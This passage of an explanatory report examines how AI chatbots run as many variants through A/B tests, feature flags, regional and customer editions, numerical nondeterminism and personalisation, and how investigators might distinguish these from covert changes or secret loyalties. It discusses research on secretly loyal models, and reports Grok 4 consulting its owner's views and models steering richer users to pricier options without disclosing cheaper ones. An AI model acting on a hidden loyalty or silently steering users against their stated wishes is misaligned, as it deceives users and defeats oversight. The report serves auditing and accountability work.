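# A/B tests and regional or customer versions of AI models as cover for covert changes

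## How one AI product is served in many versions

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT runs in many versions at once under one name. Its developer tests changes on a share of users, releases updates to a few people before the rest, adapts the product to the laws of particular countries and configures it for particular business customers. Here, a *variant* is any combination of model weights, instructions, settings and filters that some users receive and others do not. Variants usually exist for commercial, technical or legal reasons. The same methods could also deliver a version that someone has deliberately altered to favour a company, a politician or a state, and users who expect answers to differ would have little reason to find it odd.

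### The path of a request

Suppose a user in Brazil asks a chatbot about an election candidate. The app sends the question to the developer's servers with a user identifier and account details such as the country, the subscription and perhaps the organisation that pays for it. Before any model runs, the server looks up the settings for this account, which determine most of how the request is handled.

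The server then builds the model's input by putting the *system prompt* before the user's message. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or a business customer writes and the user usually does not see. Adding one line to these instructions can change how the model treats a whole subject. A filter, a separate program that is often a smaller model, may check the message for forbidden content and block or divert it.

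The same product name can cover models with different *weights*, the billions of numbers set by training that mainly determine how a model behaves. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may silently put a new checkpoint (a later saved state of the weights) or a fine-tuned variant (weights adjusted by further training) behind an unchanged model name. OpenAI gives developers who use its API a field named "system_fingerprint" to help them track such changes. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much intermediate working the model writes before it answers, so two users of the same weights can get answers that differ in care and length.

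The model produces its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each token is, and the hardware that does the arithmetic can slightly alter the result. A second filter may check the finished answer and replace it with a refusal. The user sees only the question and the answer, and a slant in the answer looks the same whichever step produced it.

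### How an A/B test assigns users

An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, called *arms*, and compares the results. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes the simplest form, using Microsoft's search engine as the example. The company splits its users into a control group, which keeps the old version, and a treatment group, which gets a new version with only one change.

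The split looks random but involves no drawing of lots at each visit. Statsig's *How Evaluation Works*, the documentation of a commercial platform for such tests, sets out the procedure:

1. The platform generates a *salt* for the experiment, a string unique to it that acts as the experiment's name in the calculation.
2. It combines the salt with the user's identifier and feeds both into SHA-256, a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a large number with no visible pattern, and always turns the same text into the same number.
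3. It divides that number by 10,000 and keeps the remainder, which places the user in one of 10,000 buckets.
4. The experiment's rules map buckets to arms. In an even split, half of the buckets get the control and half the treatment.

A user whose remainder is 7,312 might be in the treatment arm today, and will still be there tomorrow or on another device as long as the identifier and the rules don't change. The next experiment uses a different salt, so the same user might have a remainder of 1,040 and get the control. A user's arm in one experiment doesn't predict their arm in another.

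Statsig keeps no lookup list of which users belong to which arm. Its software recomputes the arm each time, while separate logs record which users the test actually reached. Someone who has the salt, the identifier and the rules as they stood on a given day can repeat the calculation to find out which arm a person was assigned to. The identifier can belong to an organisation instead of an individual, in which case everyone at a company gets the same arm and colleagues who compare answers will notice no difference. Visitors without an identifier also share a bucket, because the software hashes a missing identifier like any other. Administrators can copy a salt from one experiment to another, which puts the same people in the same groups again. Statsig offers this for series of related experiments but does not generally recommend it.

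When the test has run for long enough, analysts compare the arms on chosen measures and check whether the difference is too large to be chance. One of Bing's tests let advertisers add extra links to their ads. Revenue rose, but measures of user satisfaction fell, probably because the ads took up more of the page. The team then cut the average number of ads per search, and the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with no net effect on users. According to Kohavi, fewer than a third of ideas improve their target measure, and experiments quite often raise or lower revenue by 1% unintentionally. Because experiments routinely have unplanned effects, a slant that appears in one arm of a chatbot test is, by itself, weak evidence that somebody wanted it there.

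Chatbot developers use the same tools. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, a platform it credited with "a central role in how we ship and learn quickly" (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*).

### Flags, rollouts, regions and accounts

A *feature flag* is a setting, usually held on the server, that switches a behaviour on or off for chosen users without a new software release. Statsig calls it a feature gate and uses the same hashing for it as for its experiments. A flag's rule can combine a condition with a percentage, so that the behaviour is on for a fifth of the accounts in Germany, for example, and off for everyone else. When the setting is on the server, the app on the user's phone looks the same before and after a change.

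Flags make *staged rollouts* possible, where a developer releases a change to a small share of users and then raises the share. Bing expanded a treatment to about 10% of its users after a smaller first experiment. If a developer lowers a Statsig rule from 50% to zero and later returns it to 50%, the same half of users gets the change again. One person may see a behaviour appear, vanish and return while another never sees it. This can happen simply because an engineer withdrew a faulty update, fixed it and released it again.

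Selection by country or account follows a fixed rule, with no random assignment. The server identifies the country from the network address or billing details and applies that country's filters and instructions. It identifies the organisation from the account and applies whatever the customer's contract provides for, which may include the customer's own system prompt, looser or stricter filters, or separately trained weights. Differences in results are harder to interpret here than in an A/B test. Random assignment puts comparable people in each arm of a test, so a difference in results between large arms must come from the change or from luck. Users in two countries differ in language, in what they ask and in how they phrase it, and any of these may account for a difference in the answers.

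Some experiments assign changes to machines rather than users. Google Cloud describes using such tests for changes it cannot evaluate properly through single applications, such as those to the operating system's kernel. A typical test selects 1% of the fleet, and the change then spreads in waves. Everything that runs on a chosen machine gets the change. These infrastructure tests have no declared purpose of altering what a model writes, but they show that a variant can be tied to a computer. A user whose requests move between machines could therefore get the variant for one question but not the next.

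### How many versions there are

If a developer runs ten independent A/B tests with two arms each, users can be in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of arms. Three regional configurations and four customer tiers would raise the number of combinations to 1,024 × 3 × 4 = 12,288. If ten million users were spread evenly across these, each combination would have about 814 users. Two randomly chosen users from the same region and tier would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in the same arm of all ten tests, and on average they would be in different arms of five.

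The multiplication depends on the tests being independent, and developers do not always let them overlap. Statsig's *Layers* defines a *layer* as a pool of users that the platform divides among several experiments so that nobody is in more than one. Ten two-arm tests within a single layer yield only eleven behaviours, the unaltered product and ten treatments, or 132 with the regions and tiers. Tests isolated in this way each get fewer users and take longer to reach a result. Statsig's *Embracing overlapping A/B tests and the danger of isolating experiments* weighs this drawback against the noise that overlapping tests add to one another's results, and notes that either method lets a team run dozens of experiments at once. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (O'Brien and Tang, 2011) explains that Google uses layers to control how tests overlap, assigning users separately in each layer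 so that one web search can take part in several experiments.

A real product can have more possible versions than the worked example. In 2013 Bing ran more than 250 experiments on a typical day, and almost every user was in about 15 of them. Kohavi put the number of possible combinations at 30 billion, more than the world's population. Fifteen independent tests of five arms each would give that number. He concluded that there was "no single Bing any more".

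Such totals make any particular answer seem harder to explain than it is. Many tests change the layout of a page or the order of a menu and cannot affect what a model writes about a candidate. If only three of the ten tests in the example affect the model's text, the 12,288 combinations shrink to 8 × 12 = 96. But narrowing the count this way requires knowing which three tests those are, and the developer has that information.

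### Why one version answers differently each time

Two people can also get different answers from exactly the same variant. The first reason is deliberate randomness. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the server turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The usual formula, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) states it, is

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

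where *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Take two candidate tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the server draws the first 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the server always takes the token with the highest score, and the randomness ought to disappear.

In practice it does not, because computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example in which a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A language model performs vast numbers of such additions for every token.

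The order in which the software adds numbers depends mostly on other customers' requests. To save time, a server groups requests that arrive together into a *batch* and processes them at once. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different sizes. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch a request lands in. The paper therefore calls it incomplete to explain the variation by saying that the parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order. Changing the order of addition shifts the scores only slightly, but this matters when two candidate tokens are almost tied, because a different token at that point changes the rest of the answer.

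Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes random sampling, and sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". No single answer came up more than 78 times, so two people comparing their copies would have found a difference more than nine times in ten, even with the same model, prompt and settings. When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. A job that had taken 26 seconds on their test server then took 42 with the faster of their two implementations.

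Besides batching, reusing stored calculations can also change a model's answers. Servers often store the calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this without batching by sending requests one at a time. Answers repeated token for token with the store switched off, but could diverge when stored work was reused, because reuse changed how the server divided up the calculation. The number and type of graphics chips matter too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing these alone produced significant differences in responses, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought. Users in a region whose data centre has a different generation of chips may therefore get somewhat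 different text from identical weights.

A single mismatch between two users' answers is therefore almost useless as evidence. A difference in how often each kind of answer appears over many repetitions can be meaningful. For this reason, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* treats even the probabilities that a server reports as draws from a distribution and compares distributions. Noise of this sort also should not consistently favour anyone. If one account gets warmer words about the same candidate in run after run, rounding is a poor explanation, though an ordinary experiment or a regional setting may still be a good one.

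### Covert changes and who might make them

A *declared variant* is a version whose existence, content and audience the developer has recorded where someone outside the team that made it can check. A *covert change* is a deliberate alteration of a model's behaviour that its makers conceal from the people entitled to know of it. This idea is closely related to what security researchers call integrity, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. A change can be secret even if it is authorised, so a covert change includes one that a chief executive approves and conceals. The term excludes an engineer's accidental breach of the rules.

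Who is entitled to know about a change depends on law, contracts and the developer's own promises, and people will dispute it. A developer doesn't have to tell the public about every test of a button's colour, but it owes more disclosure to a hospital that has bought a model on stated terms or a regulator with a right of inspection.

A *secret loyalty* is a tendency to advance a particular actor's interests that someone has intentionally given a model without disclosing it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, calls that actor the principal, which could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, for example. It counts a loyalty as secret when operators, auditors or users do not know of it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* uses a narrower definition that requires the loyalty to be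 hidden from the developer as well. The wider definition is more useful here because the narrower one, though it suits cases involving a rogue employee or a foreign spy, fits poorly when the developer's own leaders gave the order.

Covert changes and secret loyalties overlap, but they are not the same. Someone could quietly make a model worse for one customer without instilling any loyalty in it, which Banerjee and Aarne would call sabotage. A slanted filter or a line in one region's system prompt can also bias the answers without altering the model's weights. Apparent loyalty can also arise unintentionally. The ICML paper mentions a deployed model, Grok 4, that systematically consulted the views of Elon Musk, who owns its developer xAI, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. If that is right, Grok 4 showed outward signs of a loyalty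 although nobody had made a covert change.

The evidence of a covert change depends on who made it. An employee acting alone has to deceive the employer, so the company's leaders have every reason to help an investigation, and its logs may well be accurate unless the employee also controlled them. An outside intruder using stolen credentials would look much the same as that employee in the logs. Banerjee and Aarne open with a hypothetical case in which Chinese intelligence officers take over the accounts of engineers at an AI company.

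A group that conceals a change with the leadership's approval is harder to expose, because it includes the people who approve changes and keep the records. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a few people might seize power with advanced AI, considers an executive at a leading AI project the most likely beneficiary of a secret loyalty, ahead of a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. There were no recorded cases to count, so the ranking is based on reasoning about who has the power to do it, and it assumes AI systems far more capable than those of the time. Forethought also judged in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the training took so much technical work. That difficulty protects the model's weights but gives less protection to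 a system prompt, which one person can edit in a minute.

A government may also press the developer to change a model. The staff who carry out the demand may believe it is lawful, or may be legally barred from discussing it, and the change can look like another adaptation to local law. It may be one. If a statute requires the change and the developer has disclosed it, the change is not covert, though users can still object to the policy. It is covert if the government requests it privately, no public rule mentions it, and the developer hides it from the customers affected.

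Suppose a user in Brazil and a user in Portugal compare answers, and the Brazilian's are more favourable to one candidate. To show that one of them had received a deliberately altered version, the difference would have to persist over enough repetitions to exceed random variation, and to follow the account or the region when both people use the same words. Outside tests can establish that much, but they cannot reveal whether the variant was an experiment, a legal requirement or a favour to somebody, because that depends on who made it, why, and whom they hid it from.

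## Ordinary reasons why two users get different answers

Before concluding that somebody altered a model on purpose, an investigator has to rule out the ordinary reasons for different answers. These are chance, experiments, regional versions, editions for particular customers, and personalisation, in which one model answers two people differently because it has different information about them. Each of these affects different people and leaves different traces. Outsiders have found some of the traces only because of how a developer built its product or because the developer made a mistake.

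### Two experiments on Claude Code

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that lets its model, Claude, write and edit software on a programmer's computer. In its *plan mode*, the model first describes the work it intends to do, and the programmer approves or rejects the plan. In March 2026, a developer building a tool to display these plans discovered that Anthropic was running an A/B test on them. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* gives a second-hand account of what he found in Claude Code's binary, the file of machine code that users install.

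The test had four arms, null, trim, cut and cap, which made the plans progressively shorter. In the strictest arm, cap, the model's instructions limited plans to 40 lines and banned prose paragraphs and context or background sections. If a plan ran over the limit, the model was to "delete prose, not file paths". When a user left plan mode, the program recorded the plan's length, whether the user had approved it and the user's arm. Anthropic managed the test through GrowthBook, an experimentation platform like Statsig. It did not notify users or give them a setting to opt out.

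AI Productivity concludes that Anthropic wanted to know whether shorter plans win approval faster. The recorded measures fit that purpose, but they would fit equally well with a test of whether Anthropic could save computing without annoying anyone. What a company measures narrows down the purpose of a test but rarely settles it. A written hypothesis, if the team kept one, would be stronger evidence.

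The developer could find the test because the wording of each arm was in the installed program, where anyone willing to decompile the file (turn the machine code back into something readable) could compare the arms. A few months earlier, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) had examined plan mode and concluded that it was largely a prompt, which Claude Code adds when the user enters the mode, with some workflow around it. If Anthropic had kept the wording on a server, the developer who found the test would have seen a short plan and nothing to explain it.

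Plan mode leaves a second trace, which users can read without decompiling anything. Ronacher noticed that Claude Code saves each plan as a file in an obscure folder on the user's disk. Two colleagues who do similar work could compare their plans from the same weeks. If one person's plans often run to 100 lines and the other's never pass 40, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The files would show that the two people were treated differently and roughly when that began, but not why.

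Anthropic's next test to attract attention concerned who could use Claude Code at all. On 21 April 2026 the company's pricing page changed. Until then the $20-a-month Pro plan had included Claude Code, and now only the Max plans, at $100 or $200 a month, did. Anthropic announced nothing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, recorded the change and the reply from Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth. Avasare wrote on Twitter that the company was running "a small test on ~2% of new prosumer signups" and that existing subscribers were unaffected. (A prosumer is an individual customer who buys a product for serious or professional use.)

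The explanation did not seem to match what people could see. Everyone Willison had spoken to was getting the new pricing page, and the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages, had already saved it. The support pages had changed too. Zitron (2026), in *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan*, compared them with an archived copy from 10 April and found that a heading about Claude Code with "your Pro or Max plan" now mentioned only Max. But some Pro subscribers reported that they could still use the tool.

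The old pricing page was back within hours. Avasare then wrote that updating the public pages for the test "was a mistake", and that this had understandably confused the 98% of people outside it. His second statement explains the conflicting evidence, since the pages changed for everyone but the offer changed for only a few. It leaves unclear whether the test continued. The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown* reported that Anthropic had reversed the removal itself, while Avasare's post mentioned only the pages. Willison suspected that the experiment was still running out of public view.

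Without the mistake, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing. Existing subscribers would have seen no change. If 2% of new sign-ups got the altered offer, somebody who opened ten fresh accounts would have had an 18% chance of seeing it at least once, and would have needed 149 accounts for a 95% chance. The archived pages made the evidence free to everyone. The episode also shows why an investigator should date and keep each statement from a company's staff. Avasare's first explanation may have been true of the test, but it left out what people were complaining about, which he addressed only later.

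Neither case counts as a covert change on this evidence. Anthropic did not tell users beforehand, but nothing suggests the teams hid the tests from their company, and Avasare acknowledged the second test the same day.

### Should users know about a test?

Developers have practical reasons not to announce experiments. By Kohavi's figures, almost every Bing user is in about 15 tests at once, and few people would read 15 notices about minor layout changes. Most ideas also fail, so most of the notices would describe changes that the company never adopted. AI Productivity, which is critical of the plan-mode test, accepts that Netflix routinely tests thumbnail images and Spotify routinely tests playlist layouts.

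Telling users about a test can also distort its results. A programmer who knows that her plans have become shorter may read them more closely than she otherwise would. Letting users opt out can distort the results even more, because the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose that half of all users are careful and approve 60% of plans, and the other half are quick and approve 90%, so the overall approval rate is 75%. Shorter plans change nobody's decisions, but half of the careful users dislike them and leave that arm of the test. If the arm started with 1,000 users, 250 careful and 500 quick ones remain. If each reviews one plan, they approve 600 of 750, or 80%, which makes the shorter plans appear to be a success.

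The case for notice depends on what a test changes. Anthropic describes plan mode as a design review before the model writes any code, and states that Claude cannot edit files until the engineer accepts the plan. The engineer therefore uses the plan to decide whether to let the model proceed. AI Productivity argues that cutting the plan's detail without warning weakens this check, and that two programmers on one team could get plans of quite different quality and never find out why. The site would have preferred a setting for choosing between short and long plans.

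Willison objected to the April test on different grounds. He teaches people to use Claude Code, had just run a course for journalists, and would not build another around a tool that might soon cost them $100 a month. He lost an hour trying to find out what had happened, and he thought the test had damaged trust in the company's prices whatever its result. The alarm arose because the public pages changed, and a properly contained test would have upset almost nobody, but defending quiet testing on that basis relies on users not finding out. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on OpenAI's competing tool Codex, responded by promising that his team would consult users well ahead of important changes. He had a commercial interest in saying so, though his distinction between important changes and all changes is sensible.

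Much of the statistical objection to an opt-out disappears if users can opt out of all experiments before the platform assigns anyone to an arm. The arms then come from the same pool and remain comparable, although the result describes only people who were willing to take part. A developer can also disclose a test after it ends, so the disclosure does not affect how users behave during it. Either measure would have answered most of the complaints about plan mode. Disclosure afterwards would also help an investigator more than a general clause in the terms of service, which establishes only that the company runs tests. Someone comparing two answers from the second week of March needs to know whether the company was running a test on that subject that week.

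### Regional versions

A developer may have told the public in advance what can change in regional versions of its models. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) describes how the company plans to adapt its models to particular countries. It builds on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Some of the rules apply to every deployment, including those in OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with governments. For example, OpenAI promises not to let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life.

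The company makes further commitments for products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may affect language and tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". Where a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each response will indicate what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT will also identify anything added.

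An outside investigator can check answers against these commitments. Suppose that ChatGPT users in two countries ask about a minister who has a conviction for fraud. The policy allows one answer to be more formal than the other, or to leave out the conviction if it carries a note about a legal restriction. Repeatedly omitting the conviction without a note does not fit the declared policy. The cause might be a faulty filter, an experiment or a deliberate change, but the investigator can rule out localisation as OpenAI describes it.

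Changes in "balance" are harder to check than omissions. Two answers could contain the same facts, but the first could give three sentences to the minister's reforms and one to the conviction, and the second the reverse. OpenAI doesn't say how far emphasis may shift before the balance of facts has changed, and it names no outside body to judge this. A company and its critics could disagree in good faith about the same pair of answers.

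The policy is also limited in scope. OpenAI makes its promises about balance and marking for products it provides directly to consumers. It does not extend them in the same terms to a system that a government runs for its officials or that a partner sells under another name. An investigator therefore needs to know who provided the product before treating an unmarked omission as a breach.

OpenAI names one localised product in the document, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that it was testing as part of ChatGPT Edu. It incorporates the local curriculum and teaching approaches. A student in Estonia and a student in Portugal who ask for help with the same equation might therefore get different methods, or one might get a worked answer and the other a hint. The pilot's purpose would explain either difference, but not a difference in how the two versions describe a political party,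 unless the curriculum treats that subject differently.

The United Arab Emirates is a harder case. On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the country. OpenAI officials told Semafor that they were designing the version for the UAE government to use. Unnamed people familiar with the project said that it would accommodate the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. One unnamed person who had worked on it said that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

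The last claim is the most serious and the least supported. It comes from one person and describes what the customer hoped for. Albergotti does not report that OpenAI agreed to it, and notes that the parties were still working out the details. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, had bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. These commercial ties give OpenAI a reason to agree, but they are not evidence that it did.

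The government version would exist alongside the ordinary one. According to Albergotti, OpenAI will still offer the global ChatGPT in the UAE, will adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and plans to tell users when a restriction applies. An official and a shopkeeper in Abu Dhabi could then get different answers to the same question, for reasons OpenAI had told a journalist about in advance. The shopkeeper should see a notice when a legal restriction applies, but the official might see none, and people outside the government might have no access to the official's version.

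OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it launched or cancelled this version. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* lists four of OpenAI's later agreements in Abu Dhabi: one with the energy company ADNOC, one to help officials apply regulations, one on investment analysis with the state investor Mubadala, and a five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, to bring OpenAI's models into government, business and education. None of the four is expressly for a chatbot with a political outlook, although the five-year agreement is broad enough to include one. An investigator who got a slanted answer from a UAE government system could cite the Semafor report as a reason to ask whether the system was this version, but could not assume that it was.

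### Editions for particular customers

Customer editions often have their own names, which make them easy to identify but may reveal little about how they behave. Nover's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Gov* describes an edition of ChatGPT for US government agencies. It resembles the edition for businesses, with security features that OpenAI claims can handle "non-public, sensitive information". If an agency employee and a member of the public get different accounts of a disputed law, the name "ChatGPT Gov" confirms that they used different products, but features that protect data would not explain the difference. The investigator would still need to know whether the two products ran the same weights, filters and system prompt that day.

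Some editions have different weights. Inception42 and Microsoft built an Arabic model called Seraj on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and sell it to governments and businesses in the region. According to a press release on Zawya, *Inception42 launches ‘Seraj’, a gamechanger in advancing Arabic AI*, the companies trained GPT-4.1 further on Arabic material about language, culture, safety and particular industries. Seraj has no stated connection to the version Semafor reported.

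The press release discloses that Seraj exists, who it is for, and what general kind of training it received. It does not disclose what the training material on culture and safety contained, which would determine how the model handles sensitive subjects. Comparing Seraj's answers with those of the original GPT-4.1 could show where the training changed them, but not whether a particular change was intended or a side effect.

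A customer's system may also keep records that a consumer product lacks. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes a project that translates a defined set of Abu Dhabi's regulations into a form that software can process. OpenAI's GPT models then help officials assess whether an application, such as one for a permit or certificate, complies. The first pilot deals with food imports. Each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and officials remain responsible for the decision. Two importers who got different assessments could ask which rule applied to each of them. If the rules and the facts were the same, the difference must have another cause, perhaps the model's version or settings, which a reference to the rule would not reveal.

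The National also notes that the system will run on computers inside the UAE. Different chips there could slightly change the wording of an assessment, but they should not make the assessments consistently more favorable to one importer.

Developers can also sell one set of weights under different safeguards. For instance, a verified security firm might get a full answer about a software flaw where an ordinary subscriber gets a refusal. The difference can be large, but it should be limited to the restricted subject. If approved customers also get more favorable answers about a politician, their access to security material doesn't explain it. An outsider can check for this by using both types of account to ask about several subjects, including some that safeguards are unlikely to cover. The developer's access terms, if the customer will share them, should show which subjects the looser safeguards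 were meant to affect.

### Different answers from the same variant

In the cases so far, the developer or a partner served different models or configurations to different people. Personalisation can make two users' answers consistently differ even when they have the same weights, system prompt, settings and filters, because the model can read their emails or has stored facts about them.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, measured how much access to a user's data changes a model's answers. In one example, a user asks for the most affordable flight to Chicago. With no information about the user, the model recommended a $91 economy ticket. With access to the user's data, and no instruction to consider the user's wealth, it found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91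 ticket was still available.

To find out whether this was typical, the researchers invented 32 people, all called Alex. The profiles covered every combination of five two-way characteristics: rich or in financial trouble, senior or junior in employment, healthy or chronically ill, settled or going through upheaval, and living in a high-income or low-income neighbourhood. The people needed a flight, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science. For each of these the model had to recommend five options from a fixed list of 200, so prices could not change and only the choice of options could. The researchers ran 325,000 trials on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, and calculated the gap

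$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[p(r) \mid \text{rich}] - \mathbb{E}[p(r) \mid \text{poor}]$$

where *p(r)* is the average price of the recommended options. A gap of zero means that rich and poor users received equally expensive recommendations on average.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every category with usable results. The gaps for three of the models were as follows.

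| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month | Flights, when the user asks for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

Some of this may be good service, since a rich traveller may prefer a better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they cannot measure whether users who expressed no preference about price were worse off. The preference is clear when users ask for the cheapest flight, yet the flights Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in response cost $336 on average for rich users and $128 for poor ones. When users instead set a numerical price limit, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

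The researchers traced the difference to its source by withholding information. When they hid the financial part of a profile from the model, the gaps on flights shrank from between $92 and $198 to between −$1 and $17. Hiding other characteristics did not reliably shrink the gaps and sometimes widened them. With employment hidden, GPT-5.5's gap on insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model relied more on the remaining financial information. None of the 13 models showed a statistically significant gap when they had no profile and could see only the subject lines of emails.

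More information sometimes narrowed the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap on flights fell from $175 after it read two emails to $91 when it could read the whole inbox, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from $248 to $59. The researchers suggest that a model that can open only two emails picks the financial ones, as Gemini did in 97% of trials, and that the other emails in a full inbox dilute their effect. One person's answers could therefore change from week to week as the inbox fills, even without an update to the model.

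An investigator can first test for personalisation by asking the question again from accounts with no stored memory and no connected email. If the difference disappears, it depended on information about the users. That doesn't rule out a covert change, because someone could design one to act only on people with certain characteristics, and removing the information would switch it off as well.

Comparing developers helps with this second possibility. The recommendations of the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models rose and fell together across the rich profiles, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When models from separate companies share a tendency, one company's secret instruction is unlikely to be the cause. A tendency in only one developer's product deserves more attention, although Gemini's $208 gap shows that unplanned behaviour can also be much stronger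 in one model than in the others.

Wealth-based steering can also look like loyalty to a company. The models tended to offer richer users premium airlines and better cabins, so an auditor who counted recommendations might find that rich customers were offered one airline unusually often. To separate the two explanations, the auditor would have to compare flights of similar price and quality, because steering by wealth alone would not favor one airline over another when their flights are equivalent.

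Users are unlikely to learn any of this from the answers. In the trials with rich users who wanted the cheapest option, the models rarely acknowledged a trade-off and usually offered the more expensive flight without mentioning that a cheaper one existed. For every trial, the researchers kept better evidence, a record of which emails and profile fields the model opened before it answered. A user whose assistant displays or exports such a record could check whether it read a pension statement before choosing a flight.

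The study used invented people, artificial lists and single requests, so it does not establish how often real shoppers meet the problem. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* reports that the study has not been peer reviewed, and that OpenAI told Bloomberg the version of ChatGPT tested differs from its consumer shopping product. The researchers accessed OpenAI's models through the developer interface, so this is a fair objection to applying the dollar figures to ChatGPT. The study still shows that two users can get consistently different answers from the same version of a model.

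### The explanations and their traces

Several of these explanations can apply at once. For example, a government employee in an experiment may also have a full inbox. The table lists what an outsider could look for in each case.

| Explanation | Who gets the different answer | What changes | What users learn | Trace outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in sampling and rounding | Anyone, at any time | Wording, and occasionally content | General documentation at most | The difference comes and goes when one person repeats the question |
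| Experiment on behaviour | A random share of users or accounts | Length, style or content of answers | Often nothing | Text of the arms in installed software; saved outputs that change on a particular date |
| Experiment on price or access | A random share, perhaps only of new customers | Which features a plan includes | Often nothing until someone asks | Archived pricing and support pages; differing offers to new accounts; staff statements |
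| Regional version | Users in one country | Language, tone, teaching methods, content that local law restricts | A published policy; in consumer ChatGPT, a promised notice in each affected answer | The notices; a difference that follows the country |
| Government or business edition | Members of one organisation | Security, instructions, filters or weights | The edition's name and a general description | Product name, contract, press releases; a difference that follows the organisation |
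| Different safeguards on one model | Customers whom the developer has approved | Refusals on restricted subjects | Terms of access | A difference that stays within those subjects |
| Personalisation | Anyone whose data or history the model can use | Choice and ranking of options, emphasis | That the model has access to the data, but rarely how it used them | The difference shrinks or disappears without the data; records of what the model read |

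## Why a deliberate change is hard to tell from an ordinary one

An investigator who finds a difference between two users' answers would ideally check whether any ordinary explanation accounts for it. Usually only the developer can do this, because outsiders don't know which experiments, regional settings and customer versions were running that day. An outsider has to judge the likelihood of a covert change from the difference itself, and that likelihood is usually much lower than it seems.

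### What a difference is worth as evidence

Most differences in how a model behaves for different users have innocent causes, and when somebody complains, the developer can truthfully reply that it runs tests. Honest and dishonest developers can both say this, so the reply should not change anyone's suspicion. A reply that names the experiment, the user's test group and the dates is more useful, because someone with access can check it.

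In an example with invented numbers, investigators compare the answers that a million pairs of users received. A covert change affects one of the two people in one pair in 1,000, and it produces a visible difference 90% of the time. Pairs without a covert change differ 30% of the time, for ordinary reasons.

| | All pairs | Pairs that differ | Pairs that still differ once declared variants are ruled out |
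|---|---|---|---|
| With a covert change | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Without a covert change | 999,000 | 299,700 | 4,995 |
| Share with a covert change | 0.1% | 0.3% | 15% |

Finding a difference raises the probability of a covert change from 0.1% to about 0.3%. An investigator who accused the developer every time two answers differed would be wrong in 333 cases out of 334. The calculation is Bayes' rule, where *C* stands for a covert change and *D* for a difference:

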